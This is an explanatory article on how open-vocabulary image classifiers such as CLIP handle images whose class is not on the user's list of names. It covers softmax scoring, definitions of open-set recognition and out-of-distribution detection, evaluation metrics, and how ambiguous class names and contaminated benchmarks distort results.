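# What counts as an unknown input when the classes are a list of names chosen by the user

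## Background: how a model classifies images with a list of names

Image classification is the task of assigning an image to one of several classes, such as "dog" or "bus". For most of the field's history, researchers fixed the classes before training. They collected labelled photographs of each class, and the finished model had one output per class and no others. Vision-language models instead learn from images paired with text, so a user can type in any class names and sort images into them without retraining the model. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), released by OpenAI in 2021. According to its code page, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet50, a conventional classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

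Researchers call a model open-vocabulary if it classifies images using a list of names chosen by the user. They call the classification zero-shot when the user supplies only names and no example images. The names form the vocabulary, or simply the list. A class is listed if its name is on the list and unlisted otherwise. An image of an unlisted class is unknown with respect to that list. For example, if the list is "dog, cat, horse", a photograph of a raccoon is unknown even if the training data included thousands of raccoons.

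### From an image and a list to an answer

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a row of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the two together. At each step, they compared every image in a batch with every caption in it, then adjusted both networks to make each image more similar to its own caption than to the others. The vector for a photograph of a dog therefore ends up closer to the vector for "a photo of a dog" than to the vectors for most other phrases. Because each image's own caption was always in the batch, training rewarded relative similarity and never included an image for which every available phrase was wrong.

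Classification reuses the same comparison, with the user's names in place of the captions. The program puts each name into a template, usually "a photo of a ...", which resembles a caption more than a bare noun does. In OpenAI's tests, this template raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the names alone. The text encoder then converts each phrase into a vector. These vectors do not depend on the image, so the program can compute them once and reuse them.

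Next, the image encoder converts the image into a vector, and the program computes the cosine similarity between this vector and each text vector. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The softmax function then turns the similarities into positive shares that add up to one. For a list of $K$ names with similarities $s_1, \dots, s_K$, the share of name $i$ is

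$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between similarities and a high one flattens them. CLIP learned its temperature during training, and the released code multiplies the similarities by 100, which amounts to $\tau = 0.01$. (Some papers call the multiplier itself the temperature: *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) gives CLIP's default as 100.) The name with the largest share is the answer.

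An example on OpenAI's code page shows how much the temperature matters. The image is a diagram of CLIP, and the list holds three phrases. CLIP gives "a diagram" 99.3%, "a dog" 0.4% and "a cat" 0.3%. Working backwards through the formula shows that the cosine similarity for "a diagram" is only about 0.055 higher than the one for "a dog". Multiplying this gap by 100 and taking the exponential gives a ratio of about 236 to 1. At a temperature of 1, the same three similarities would give shares of 34.6%, 32.8% and 32.6%. The temperature never changes the order of the names, and so never changes the answer, but it does change how confident the answer looks. This matters when someone uses the share to decide whether to trust the answer.

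### Why the answer is always on the list

The softmax shares add up to one over whatever names the user supplied, and the program returns the name with the largest share, so it has no way to return "none of these". If the user deletes "a diagram" from the list in OpenAI's example, the two remaining shares keep their ratio but increase until they add up to one. The program then labels the same image "a dog", with a share of about 58%.

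The same happens with a longer list. OpenAI's page also gives CLIP's result for an image from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with all 100 class names on the list. CLIP ranks "snake" first with 65.3% and "turtle" second with 12.3%. If "snake" were not on the list, CLIP would answer "turtle" with about 35%.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, write the prediction as $f(x, V)$, a function of the image $x$ and the vocabulary $V$. A conventional classifier takes only $x$ as input, because its classes are part of the trained network. When OpenAI's researchers introduced CLIP, they acknowledged that the model can choose only among the concepts supplied to it, and that it will give some result for any class a developer defines.

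Some open-vocabulary models, such as SigLIP, replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each similarity into a score separately, so the scores need not add up to one. All the scores can therefore be low at once, but a program that takes the highest still returns a name from the list.

The program can give another output only if someone adds a rejection rule. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) describe the usual form in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*. The program computes a rejection score for each image, such as the highest cosine similarity or the highest softmax share, and compares it with a threshold $\theta$. If the score reaches $\theta$, the program returns the top name; otherwise it reports "unknown". The alternative is to add negative names to the list, which are extra text entries meant to match images that belong to none of the user's classes.

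In both examples above, the top share fell when the right name was removed from the list, from 99% to 58% and from 65% to 35%. A threshold rule depends on such drops. But a photograph of a dog could also have a top share as low as 58% if the list contained both "dog" and "wolf", so a share of 58% does not by itself show that the right name is missing.

### The closed-set assumption and open-set recognition

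The problem is older than CLIP. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues observed in *Toward Open Set Recognition* that almost all experiments in visual recognition assumed a closed set, meaning that every class in the test was already known at training time. This rarely holds outside the laboratory. For example, a biologist may want to recognise one species of fish while the camera records everything else that swims past. They gave the name open-set recognition to the task of classifying inputs from the known classes and rejecting all others, and insisted that returning the most likely class is not enough.

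They argued that the support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, separates classes with a flat boundary and gives everything on one side the same label, however far it lies from any training example. In their illustration, the class of interest is "dog", and the training data also includes frogs and birds. A raccoon, which is not in the training data, lands on the dog side of the boundary because nothing limits how far the label "dog" extends.

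Scheirer and colleagues called the region far from all training data open space. They defined open space risk as the volume of open space that the classifier assigns to the class of interest, divided by the total volume it assigns to that class. Open-set recognition then means minimising a weighted sum of this risk and the ordinary error on the training data. Drawing the class boundary tightly around the training examples lowers open space risk but makes the classifier reject new images of the same class.

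They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times |\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}| + |\text{target classes}|}}$$

The target classes are the ones the system has to identify. Openness is zero when there are ten training classes, ten target classes and ten test classes. If the system trains on ten classes and has to identify the same ten, but the test contains ninety, openness rises to about 55%.

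CLIP chooses the name with the highest similarity, which gives it the same geometry as the dog and raccoon example. Every image vector is closest to some text vector on the list, even when it is not close to any of them, so the listed names divide up the whole space. But under the 2013 definition, a class is unknown if it was missing from training, whereas a user of CLIP chooses the known classes after training has ended.

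Ren and colleagues distinguish open-set from open-vocabulary recognition by how each handles a new class. An open-set classifier must flag it as unknown, while an open-vocabulary model can name it once somebody adds its name to the list. An open-vocabulary model may therefore have no way to reject an input.

### Out-of-distribution detection and the two kinds of shift

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that differ from a reference distribution, traditionally that of the training data. Much of the work on CLIP uses this name. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) surveyed OOD detection together with open-set recognition and concluded that in ordinary classification the two fields tackle the same problem, which is to reject images of new classes while still classifying images of known classes correctly.

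Much of the difference between open-set recognition and OOD detection is convention. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one dataset by class, for example treating six of the ten handwritten digits as known and the other four as unknown. Researchers in OOD detection treat one whole dataset as known and use others as unknown. They also allow extra training data, which researchers in open-set recognition discourage. In OOD detection, the known images might come from CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and the unknown ones might be photographs of house numbers. These differ in how the pictures look as well as in what they show, so a high score on such a pair doesn't show which difference the detector picked up.

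Yang and colleagues separate these differences into two kinds of shift. Semantic shift is a change in the class an image shows, as when a classifier of dogs and cats is given a photo of a raccoon. Covariate shift is a change in how an image looks while its class stays the same, as when the classifier is given a pencil sketch of a dog. Most work on OOD detection aims to reject only images with semantic shift, although researchers disagree about whether some applications should also reject images with covariate shift.

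Papers on CLIP use the terms of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection with different meanings. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, for example, uses the text vector of each name as the prototype of an "in-distribution" class. In that paper, a class is "in-distribution" if its name is on the list and "out-of-distribution" otherwise.

### How to measure rejection

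Suppose a test contains 100 images of listed classes (known images) and 100 images of unlisted classes (unknown images). Someone sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95 of the known images and gets the following counts.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Known images (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Unknown images (100) | 40 | 60 |

Recall is the share of known images that the system accepts, here 95%. The false positive rate is the share of unknown images that it accepts, here 40%. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of the known images, this rate is called FPR95, and a lower value is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) used FPR95 for OOD detection. Precision is the share of accepted images that are known, here 95 out of 135, or about 70%.

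All three figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a random known image gets a higher score than a random unknown one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. For example, if three known images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and two unknown images score 0.7 and 0.4, the known image has the higher score in five of the six known-unknown pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

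Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a softmax share can be a poor measure of confidence and still be a usable rejection score, provided the threshold is set appropriately. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a classifier on handwritten digits and then gave it images of typeface characters. The top softmax share averaged 92% on these characters, as if the classifier had recognised them. Genuine digits tended to score even higher, however, and the top share separated the two groups with an AUROC of 85%.

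AUROC and FPR95 also don't reflect how common unknown images are. If the test above had contained 1,000 unknown images instead of 100, and the system had still accepted 40% of them, FPR95 would have been the same. Precision would have fallen from 70% to 19%, because the system would have accepted 400 unknown images along with the 95 known ones. Miller and colleagues prefer precision and recall for this reason, and report precision at 95% recall and recall at 95% precision.

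Their version counts a known image as a success only if the model also gives it the right name. The usual AUROC and FPR95 count a photograph of a dog that the system accepts and labels "cat" as a correct acceptance, so papers that use them need to report classification accuracy on the listed classes separately.

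## Unknown means not on the user's list

Computing an AUROC or an FPR95 requires deciding which test images count as unknown. The 2013 rule, which defines unknowns by the training classes, works badly for CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so under that rule hardly any everyday object would count as unknown, even when its name is not on the user's list.

Miller and colleagues apply the closed-set assumption to the user's list, which they call the query set, instead of the training set. In their definition, a test is closed-set if the query set includes every class that appears in the test images, and open-set if some image shows a class outside it. They argue that vision-language models still face the open-set problem because the program compares each image only with the names on the list, however many classes the model could recognise. They were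 responding to the view that these models escape the problem because their training data covers nearly everything.

Their test follows from this definition. They run every image twice, first with all the class names in the dataset and then without the name of the image's own class. The model and image stay the same, but deleting the name turns a known image into an unknown one. The method needs accurate labels, because if a photograph labelled "desk" also shows a monitor, deleting "desk" may leave a correct name on the list.

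In their survey of work on CLIP, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) define OOD detection with CLIP in the same way, as finding images that belong to none of the class texts the user provides. They set aside two older definitions. The first covered images from outside the training distribution, but CLIP's training data may include thousands of raccoons. The second covered images that the model cannot, or does not want to, generalise to, but CLIP can recognise a raccoon. The words "does not want to" come close to the new definition if they refer to the user, because the list records what the user wants.

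### How the definition took shape

Experiments used the new definition before anyone stated it. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave CLIP the names of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and measured how well it separated CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. They then swapped the roles of the two datasets. The AUROC was 69% with CIFAR-100 as the known dataset and 89% with CIFAR-10. The model and images were the same both times, so which images counted as known depended only on the names they typed in. Their notation still described the known classes through a dataset of labelled examples.

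Later that year, *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defined a task in which the system receives the names of the "seen" classes but no training images. It has to assign each image of a seen class to the right name and detect images that belong to none of the seen classes. In the older literature, "seen" meant that the model had learned the class in training. Here nobody trains on the named classes, so the word can only mean "listed".

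In Esmaeilpour and colleagues' main example, the list is "airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog" and the image shows a boat. They call "boat" an unseen class, although the 400 million internet images CLIP was trained on almost certainly include boats. Their method uses what CLIP has learned about unlisted things. It generates words that might describe the image and compares the image with these words and the listed names. If the generated words match better, the method treats the image as unknown.

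Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, explicitly define the known classes by the task at hand, and OOD relative to those classes, "not the data distribution during pre-training". Their detector is a function of the image, the two encoders and the set of class names, so changing the names changes the detector. In their experiments, one CLIP model worked with separate lists of bird species, car models, foods and pet breeds without retraining. They also built a harder test from similar classes, in which "dog" is listed and "wolf" is not.

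In their survey, Miyai and colleagues credit their definition to these last two papers. Ming and colleagues do state it. Esmaeilpour and colleagues set the same task but don't say that the pre-training data is irrelevant to what counts as unknown.

The list-based definition is now common, though the older wording still appears alongside it. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces OOD data as classes "unseen during training", but its formal section defines the known classes as a set of $K$ labels and the unknown ones as labels outside that set. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same formal definition. Under the wording in Hu and colleagues' introduction, a raccoon would count as known to CLIP, but under the formal definition it is unknown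 unless one of the $K$ labels covers it.

### The definition applied to one photograph

Let $C(v)$ be the set of classes that a name $v$ covers. For an image $x$ whose true class is $y$, and a vocabulary $V$,

$$x \text{ is unknown} \iff y \notin \bigcup_{v \in V} C(v)$$

In words, $x$ is unknown if and only if no name in $V$ covers $y$. Whether $x$ is unknown does not depend on the model or its training data. Under this definition, adding a name to the list can make an unknown image known, but never the reverse. The formula takes coverage as given, although real names can be ambiguous or overlap.

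Miyai and colleagues write the condition differently, as $P(\mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}) \neq P(\mathcal{Y}_{\text{OOD}})$, meaning that the known and unknown images have different distributions of classes. This condition alone is too weak, because a collection that is half dogs and half cats has a different distribution from one that is nine-tenths dogs and one-tenth cats, but neither contains an unknown image if both names are on the list. They add the missing condition in their next sentence, where they say that a detector should reject images whose meaning lies outside the listed classes.

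Now take one photograph of a wolf and three lists.

| Vocabulary | Name that covers the wolf | Status of the photograph | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, horse | none | unknown | "unknown" |
| dog, wolf, cat, horse | wolf | known | "wolf" |
| animal, vehicle, building | animal | known | "animal" |

The model and the vector it computes for the photograph are the same in every row. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that the photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "wolf", 0.26 with "dog", 0.20 with "cat" and 0.19 with "horse". At CLIP's usual temperature, "dog" gets a softmax share of 99.7% with the first list, and "wolf" gets 98.2% with the second. The wrong answer has a higher share than the right one, so a rejection rule based on the top share would do badly on this photograph. But whether the photograph counts as unknown doesn't depend on the rule.

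The definition also applies to each image, not to the collection it comes from. When the list is the 1,000 ImageNet classes, researchers have often taken unknown images from collections such as Places, which contains photographs of scenes, and Textures. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) cites an earlier manual check in which 59.5% of the sampled Places images and 25.6% of the Textures images showed an ImageNet class. In its own check of SUN, another collection of scenes, the figure was 26.2%. A test that treats all these images as unknown penalises a system for correctly accepting some of them. *NegRefine* therefore leaves these three collections out of its main test and uses sources with few such images, including iNaturalist, where the earlier check found 2.5%. These percentages hold only for the ImageNet list, and with a list of 101 foods, most of the same photographs would be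 unknown.

### Listed or unlisted, familiar or unfamiliar

A class is familiar to a model if training has prepared the model to match images of the class with its name. Familiarity is a matter of degree and differs between models, whereas only the user decides which classes are listed. The table covers the four combinations of listed or unlisted and familiar or unfamiliar. The user's list is "dog, cat, horse", except in one case where the user has added the name of a gadget released after the model's training ended.

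| | Familiar to the model | Unfamiliar to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | A dog. Correct output: "dog" | The new gadget, with its name on the list. Correct output: the gadget's name |
| Unlisted | A raccoon. Correct output: "unknown" | The new gadget, without its name on the list. Correct output: "unknown" |

The raccoon is familiar but unlisted, and the system must reject it because every name it could return is false. If someone uses the program to count dogs on a wildlife camera, a raccoon labelled "dog" inflates the count, however many raccoons the training data contained. The second run in the test by Miller and colleagues covers this case. CLIP named about 62% of the ImageNet photographs correctly with the full list, so it recognised many of the images that became unknown when their names were removed. The model's knowledge of raccoons can still help, but only if someone uses it,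 for example by adding "raccoon" as a negative name.

The gadget is hard to classify when its name is on the list. The system should accept the image and return that name, but a model that never learned to link the name to such images may give the pair a low similarity. The system then either returns another listed name or rejects the image as unknown. Lowering the threshold may allow the system to accept the gadget, but it will also accept unlisted images with similar scores. The score alone doesn't show whether a class is missing from the list or is one the model learned poorly.

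*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) counted how often concepts appeared in the training data of several models and compared the counts with zero-shot accuracy. Average accuracy was significantly lower for concepts that never appeared than for those that did. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the count, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples by about the same factor.

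Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *What Remains OOD?*. They tested 37 models on 30,752 images of concepts in seven categories, including recent, fictional and culturally specific things. They paired each image with the name of its concept and checked whether the model's similarity score for the pair exceeded a threshold. To set the threshold for each model, they took 2,000 images from ordinary datasets and found each image's highest similarity to any of the 553 concept phrases in the test. They then chose the threshold so that only about 5% of these images exceeded it.

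The similarity between an image and the right name passed this threshold for 79.8% of the images with the best model and 1.3% with the worst. On a harder subset of 14,285 images, the range was 0.5% to 59.6%.

These rates probably overstate how often an ordinary user would meet the problem. Luo and colleagues removed images that resembled common classes, and some of their categories vary the viewpoint or surroundings rather than the class. They chose the harder subset by picking images that one of OpenAI's CLIP models matched poorly with their names. Many of the images came from web searches, so this step may have favoured images that did not show the named concept, for which a poor match is correct.

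The same selection affects the comparison over time. On the harder subset, average recognition rose from 22.8% for models released in 2021 to 52.4% for models from 2025. But all the 2021 models were versions of OpenAI's CLIP, the family Luo and colleagues had used to pick difficult images. On the full set, the rise was smaller, from 61.6% to 72.5%, and the 2023 and 2025 groups each scored lower than the group from the year before.

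### Does the training data still matter?

Someone could object that a listed name is only a string of letters until training connects it with images. If a user lists a gadget that was absent from the model's training, the model may match images to that name almost at random, so it is unclear in what sense the gadget is on the list.

Suppose two models receive the same photograph of a wolf and the same list, which includes "wolf". One returns "wolf", and the other, which learned little about wolves, rejects the photograph. Under the list-based definition, the rejection is a mistake. If "unknown" meant unfamiliar to the model, the rejection would be correct, and a model could avoid errors by learning less.

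Training data determines whether a system can detect that an image belongs to a listed class, but not whether the image does belong to one. Miyai and colleagues call unknown images "completely unrelated" to CLIP's pre-training data and its ability to generalise. This is right as a definition, but it would be wrong about performance, which does depend on the pre-training data. Anyone choosing a model for specialised images therefore needs to know how well its training data covers the classes they plan to list.

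Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, similarly distinguish being unknown from looking unusual to a model. They studied detectors built on conventional classifiers, which flag an image if the classifier is uncertain or the image's features are far from those of the training images. They argue that neither is the same as being out-of-distribution. For example, a classifier can be uncertain whether a photograph shows a dog or a wolf when both are known classes. They also argue that the resulting errors persist even with larger models and more data.

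### Recent papers with a different definition

Some recent papers still define unknown inputs by what was missing from the training data. *Multi-Agent Cooperative Learning for Robust Vision-Language Alignment under OOD Concepts* (2026) uses "OOD concepts" for concepts absent from a model's pre-training data. Its aim is to make the model handle such concepts better, not to reject them. The paper therefore uses "OOD" for cases like the listed gadget, while other researchers use the term for cases like the raccoon.

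Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, argue against definitions based on categories. They say that the categories a vision-language model learns are open-ended and have no clear boundaries, so nobody can list them all. They add that nobody can verify that a category was absent from training, because most developers do not release their training data. They instead ask whether training modelled the meaning of an object well enough. They count an object as OOD if it is marginal to the scene or appears in an unusual form, even if its category is common.

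Lin and colleagues' argument is strong against definitions based on absence from training. It is weaker against a list, because the list is finite and the user wrote it, although the boundaries of a listed name can still be vague. Their definition also gives the wrong result for a system that has to follow a list. For example, a system with "dog" on its list should not reject a dog at the edge of a street scene. Lin and colleagues find their OOD examples by running several CLIP-like models, looking for poor matches, and then having a human check them, so a different choice of models could change which objects count as OOD.

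Luo and colleagues go further and call a concept OOD for a model if the similarity between an image and the name of its concept doesn't exceed the model's threshold. They rightly argue that a fixed set of labels no longer describes what a pre-trained model can recognise, and their measure is useful for comparing models. But it can't be the standard for judging whether a program rejects the right images, because a wolf that CLIP recognises would not be OOD, even when the list is "dog, cat, horse" and the program is about to return "dog".

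Luo and colleagues also ran a list-based test on their images, using the breeds in a dataset of pet photographs as the known classes. The detector had an AUROC of 83.0% and an FPR95 of 65.0% on the full set, and 83.1% and 65.8% on the harder subset. It separated both sets from the pets about equally well, even though all 37 models had recognised the concepts in the harder subset less often than those in the full set.

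## Which images a class name covers

The list-based definition assumes that someone has decided what each name covers. But two users can mean different things by the same name, and a text encoder's representation of the name can differ from what a user means. It is therefore better to treat the vocabulary as a set of meanings, each with a name. In the formula, $C(v)$ is the set of classes the user means by $v$, regardless of how a dictionary defines the word or how CLIP encodes it.

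| Name on the list | What the photograph shows | Status | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| laptop | a notebook computer | known | whether the two words mean the same to the user |
| dog | a dalmatian | known | the fact that dalmatians are dogs |
| dalmatian | a Great Pyrenees | unknown | whether the user really meant the breed |
| crane | a crane on a building site | known or unknown | whether the user meant the machine or the bird |
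| sorrel, meaning a colour of horse | a sorrel horse | known | the user's meaning, even if the encoder links the word to a plant |
| dog | a cyclist, with a dog in the background | known or unknown | whether any listed object counts or only the main one |

### Synonyms, parents and siblings

Adding a synonym to the list doesn't change which images are known, but it changes the scores. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include both "laptop" and "notebook". Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, ran OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on the images of both classes. It labelled 44.6% of the laptops "notebook" and 35.8% "laptop". When two names match an image equally well, the softmax gives them equal shares, so neither can get more than 50%. A rule that rejects images with a low top share may then reject a laptop because the list has two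 names for it. The user can avoid this by deleting one of the names or adding their shares.

A dalmatian counts as known if "dog" is on the list, but CLIP often matches images poorly with broad names. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind. They added 820 broader classes to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so that a picture of a leopard also counted as "big cat", "feline" and "animal". For each broader class, they scored every image by its similarity to the broad name and, separately, by its highest similarity to any of the ImageNet names under it.

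Mean average precision is 100 when a ranking puts every image of a class above every other image. With the smaller of two CLIP models, the broad names scored 24.9 and the specific names 58.7. The specific names scored higher for 775 of the 820 classes. Larger models didn't close the gap, which was 37.7 points for a small OpenCLIP model and 42.2 for the largest one trained on the same data. A model trained only on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection whose labels include many broad classes, had a gap of 3.1 points, but it was much worse at the specific classes.

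Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to how people write captions: they tend to name the specific thing they photographed. Some of the 820 classes are as abstract as "signal" or "location", so the average gap is probably larger than the gap for an everyday word like "dog". Still, a user who wants to find all dogs may get better results by listing the breeds and having the program report each one as "dog". The list should also include "dog" itself, because a mongrel belongs to none of the breeds.

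If the list has "dalmatian" but not "dog", a Great Pyrenees is unknown. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) argue in *ImageNet-OOD* that such cases can be undecidable. In their example, the known classes are "dog" and "vehicle", and the image shows a cat. A classifier that separates dogs from vehicles might also be separating animals from vehicles, and then the cat would be an odd-looking member of a known class. The argument is reasonable for a classifier trained on photographs, because the photographs don't determine how broad the class is. It is weaker when the user types the class names, because a user who meant all animals could have typed "animal" instead of "dog".

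Siblings are also hard to reject. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested detectors built mostly on conventional ImageNet classifiers and set to accept 95% of the known images. The best detector accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifiers often confused with the listed "sea lion", and 84% of the doughnuts, which resemble the listed "bagel". Yet a classifier with "fur seal" among its classes identified 92% of the seals correctly, so the difference was visible in the photographs.

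### Words with more than one meaning

CLIP's text encoder turns "a photo of a crane" into the same vector whether the user means the bird or the machine. ImageNet has a separate class for each, and both are called "crane". If a program used only that word for both classes, their text vectors would be identical and every image would match both equally well. *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) found that half of ImageNet's word labels also belong to another WordNet concept, and that 38% of its classes share a label word with another visual class. WordNet includes rare senses, so fewer of these words would be ambiguous to an ordinary user.

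A name whose meaning is obvious to the user can also have a different meaning for the encoder. In ImageNet "sorrel" is a colour of horse, but elsewhere the word usually refers to a plant. Kisel and colleagues report that OpenCLIP recognised none of the sorrel horses under the name "sorrel" and 98% of them under "common sorrel horse". The horses were known inputs under either name, because the class was the same. A photograph of the plant would still have been unknown, even though it might have matched the word "sorrel" very well.

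People can also mean different things by the same name. In British English, "weasel" means a few small species, while in American English it can mean the whole weasel family, including minks and polecats. If two users type the same list with "weasel" in it, a photograph of a mink can therefore be a known input for one and an unknown input for the other.

### How the wording of a name changes accuracy

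"Sorrel" is an extreme case, but many other names also give low accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the images. Kisel and colleagues compared ImageNet's original names with the ones OpenAI wrote for CLIP, then tried further changes. The table gives some of the largest gains in OpenCLIP's accuracy.

| Name before | Accuracy | Name after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| bluetick | 0% | Bluetick Coonhound | 78% |
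| notebook, notebook computer | 16% | notebook computer | 66% |
| vespa | 42% | motor scooter | 82% |
| canoe | 48% | kayak | 100% |

Replacing "canoe" with "kayak" raises accuracy because every "canoe" image in ImageNet's validation set shows a kayak, but "kayak" would be the wrong name for a user who wants canoes. Accuracy on a dataset measures agreement with its labels, so a new name can raise it by covering different images. Changing one name can also affect accuracy on another class, because an image may match both names. When Kisel and colleagues replaced "coffeemaker" with "coffeepot", accuracy on "espresso machine" rose from 50% to 72%, although they hadn't changed that name. They found their changes by trial and error, so gains on new images may be smaller.

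*Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) looked for patterns in such errors. CLIP's first choice was right for 64.2% of ImageNet images, but the right name was among its top five for 89.4%. In some of the 12,605 images where the right name was in the top five but not first, that name left out the parent class. For example, CLIP chose "Asian elephant", which contains the word "elephant", over "tusker". Other names were too broad, such as "balloon", whose images CLIP mostly labelled as airships. Changing the name to "hot-air balloon" often fixed this.

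In *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models*, Parisot, Yang and McDonagh (2023) replaced human-written class names with artificial words. They adjusted each word's vector until CLIP classified a set of labelled photographs well, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. With 16 photographs per class, average accuracy over eleven datasets rose from 69.4% to 82.8% on the classes with learned names. On the other classes, which kept their ordinary names, accuracy stayed at 74.2% when CLIP chose among those classes alone.

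They also learned names for an object detector and compared each with about 3,000 ordinary words. The learned name for "arctic", a kind of overshoe, was closest to "boot". "Postbox" moved towards "mailbox" and "wall socket" towards "outlet", presumably because American English dominates the training data.

The method is no longer zero-shot, because the labelled images now determine what each name covers. Any mistakes in the labels carry over to the learned names. For example, in a dataset of street scenes, the learned name for "tricycle" moved towards "rickshaw" and "cart", and Parisot and colleagues suspect that the labels were wrong.

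### How ambiguous names spoiled the benchmarks

Researchers who test detectors with the ImageNet list have usually taken their unknown images from another collection, using classes whose labels are not on the list. Bitterwolf and colleagues manually checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets, and *NegRefine* cites their results for Places and Textures. The table gives the share of supposedly unknown images that showed an ImageNet class, excluding those the team could not decide on.

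| Test set | Images showing a listed class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

A test image meant to be unknown can show a known class for two reasons. In categorical contamination, the image's own class overlaps with a known one. The Places class "hayfield", for example, falls under the ImageNet class "hay", and the largest group in Species is fungi, most of which belong to the ImageNet class "mushroom". In incidental contamination, the individual photograph happens to show a known class, as when a picture labelled "table knife" also shows a plate, or when the stripes in a picture labelled "striped" are those of a zebra.

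Using WordNet didn't prevent the categorical kind, because its hierarchy has gaps. For instance, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other class of dog, but its images mostly show German shepherds, which are on the ImageNet list.

Most of a detector's measured errors can come from test images that are labeled unknown but show a listed class. On Places, even a perfect detector set to accept 95% of the images that show a listed class would have a false positive rate of about 57%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed errors on Species contained a listed object.

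Test images that contain a known class also distort some detectors' scores more than others. One photograph shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A strong classifier recognised the pole, which was counted as an error, while a weaker one missed it and was counted as correct for rejecting the image. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images, false positive rates fell, in some cases by more than half, and the gaps between detectors widened.

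They then built a cleaner test set called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They started from classes that seemed hard but clearly unlisted, 35 of them from Species, and checked the definitions of difficult ones. Each ImageNet class has several keywords, and they excluded anything that fitted even one. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because "orangutan" is a keyword for an ImageNet class, even though the Latin name of that class refers only to the Bornean species. They kept northern elephant seals because they are not sea lions, which are an ImageNet class.

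The three researchers then looked at every image and removed it if a listed object was even partly visible, if they were in doubt, or if the unlisted object was missing. Since nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, they displayed a classifier's top five predictions beside each image. This may have made them more likely to miss objects that the classifier also missed. They chose the unlisted classes by hand, so an error rate on NINCO does not estimate how often a detector would fail in everyday use.

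Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky applied stricter rules to names when they built ImageNet-OOD, a test set of 31,807 images in 637 classes. They removed every class above or below an ImageNet class in WordNet. They also removed all living things, because WordNet doesn't connect labels such as "herbivore" to all the animals they cover, such as cattle, which ImageNet lists. They then spent 20 hours discarding classes that people can't tell from an ImageNet class by eye, such as "viola", which looks like the listed "violin". As a result, ImageNet-OOD can't be used to test how detectors handle an unlisted animal that resembles a listed one, as much of NINCO does.

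The older test sets remain in use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-O as a valuable benchmark, along with NINCO and ImageNet-OOD.

The known images have similar problems. An expert working with Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation images for four members of the weasel family. Only one image in the class "black-footed ferret" showed that species, and 80% showed domestic ferrets. The class also has "ferret" among its keywords, so most of its images are known only if that keyword counts as a name for the class.

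### Images with several objects

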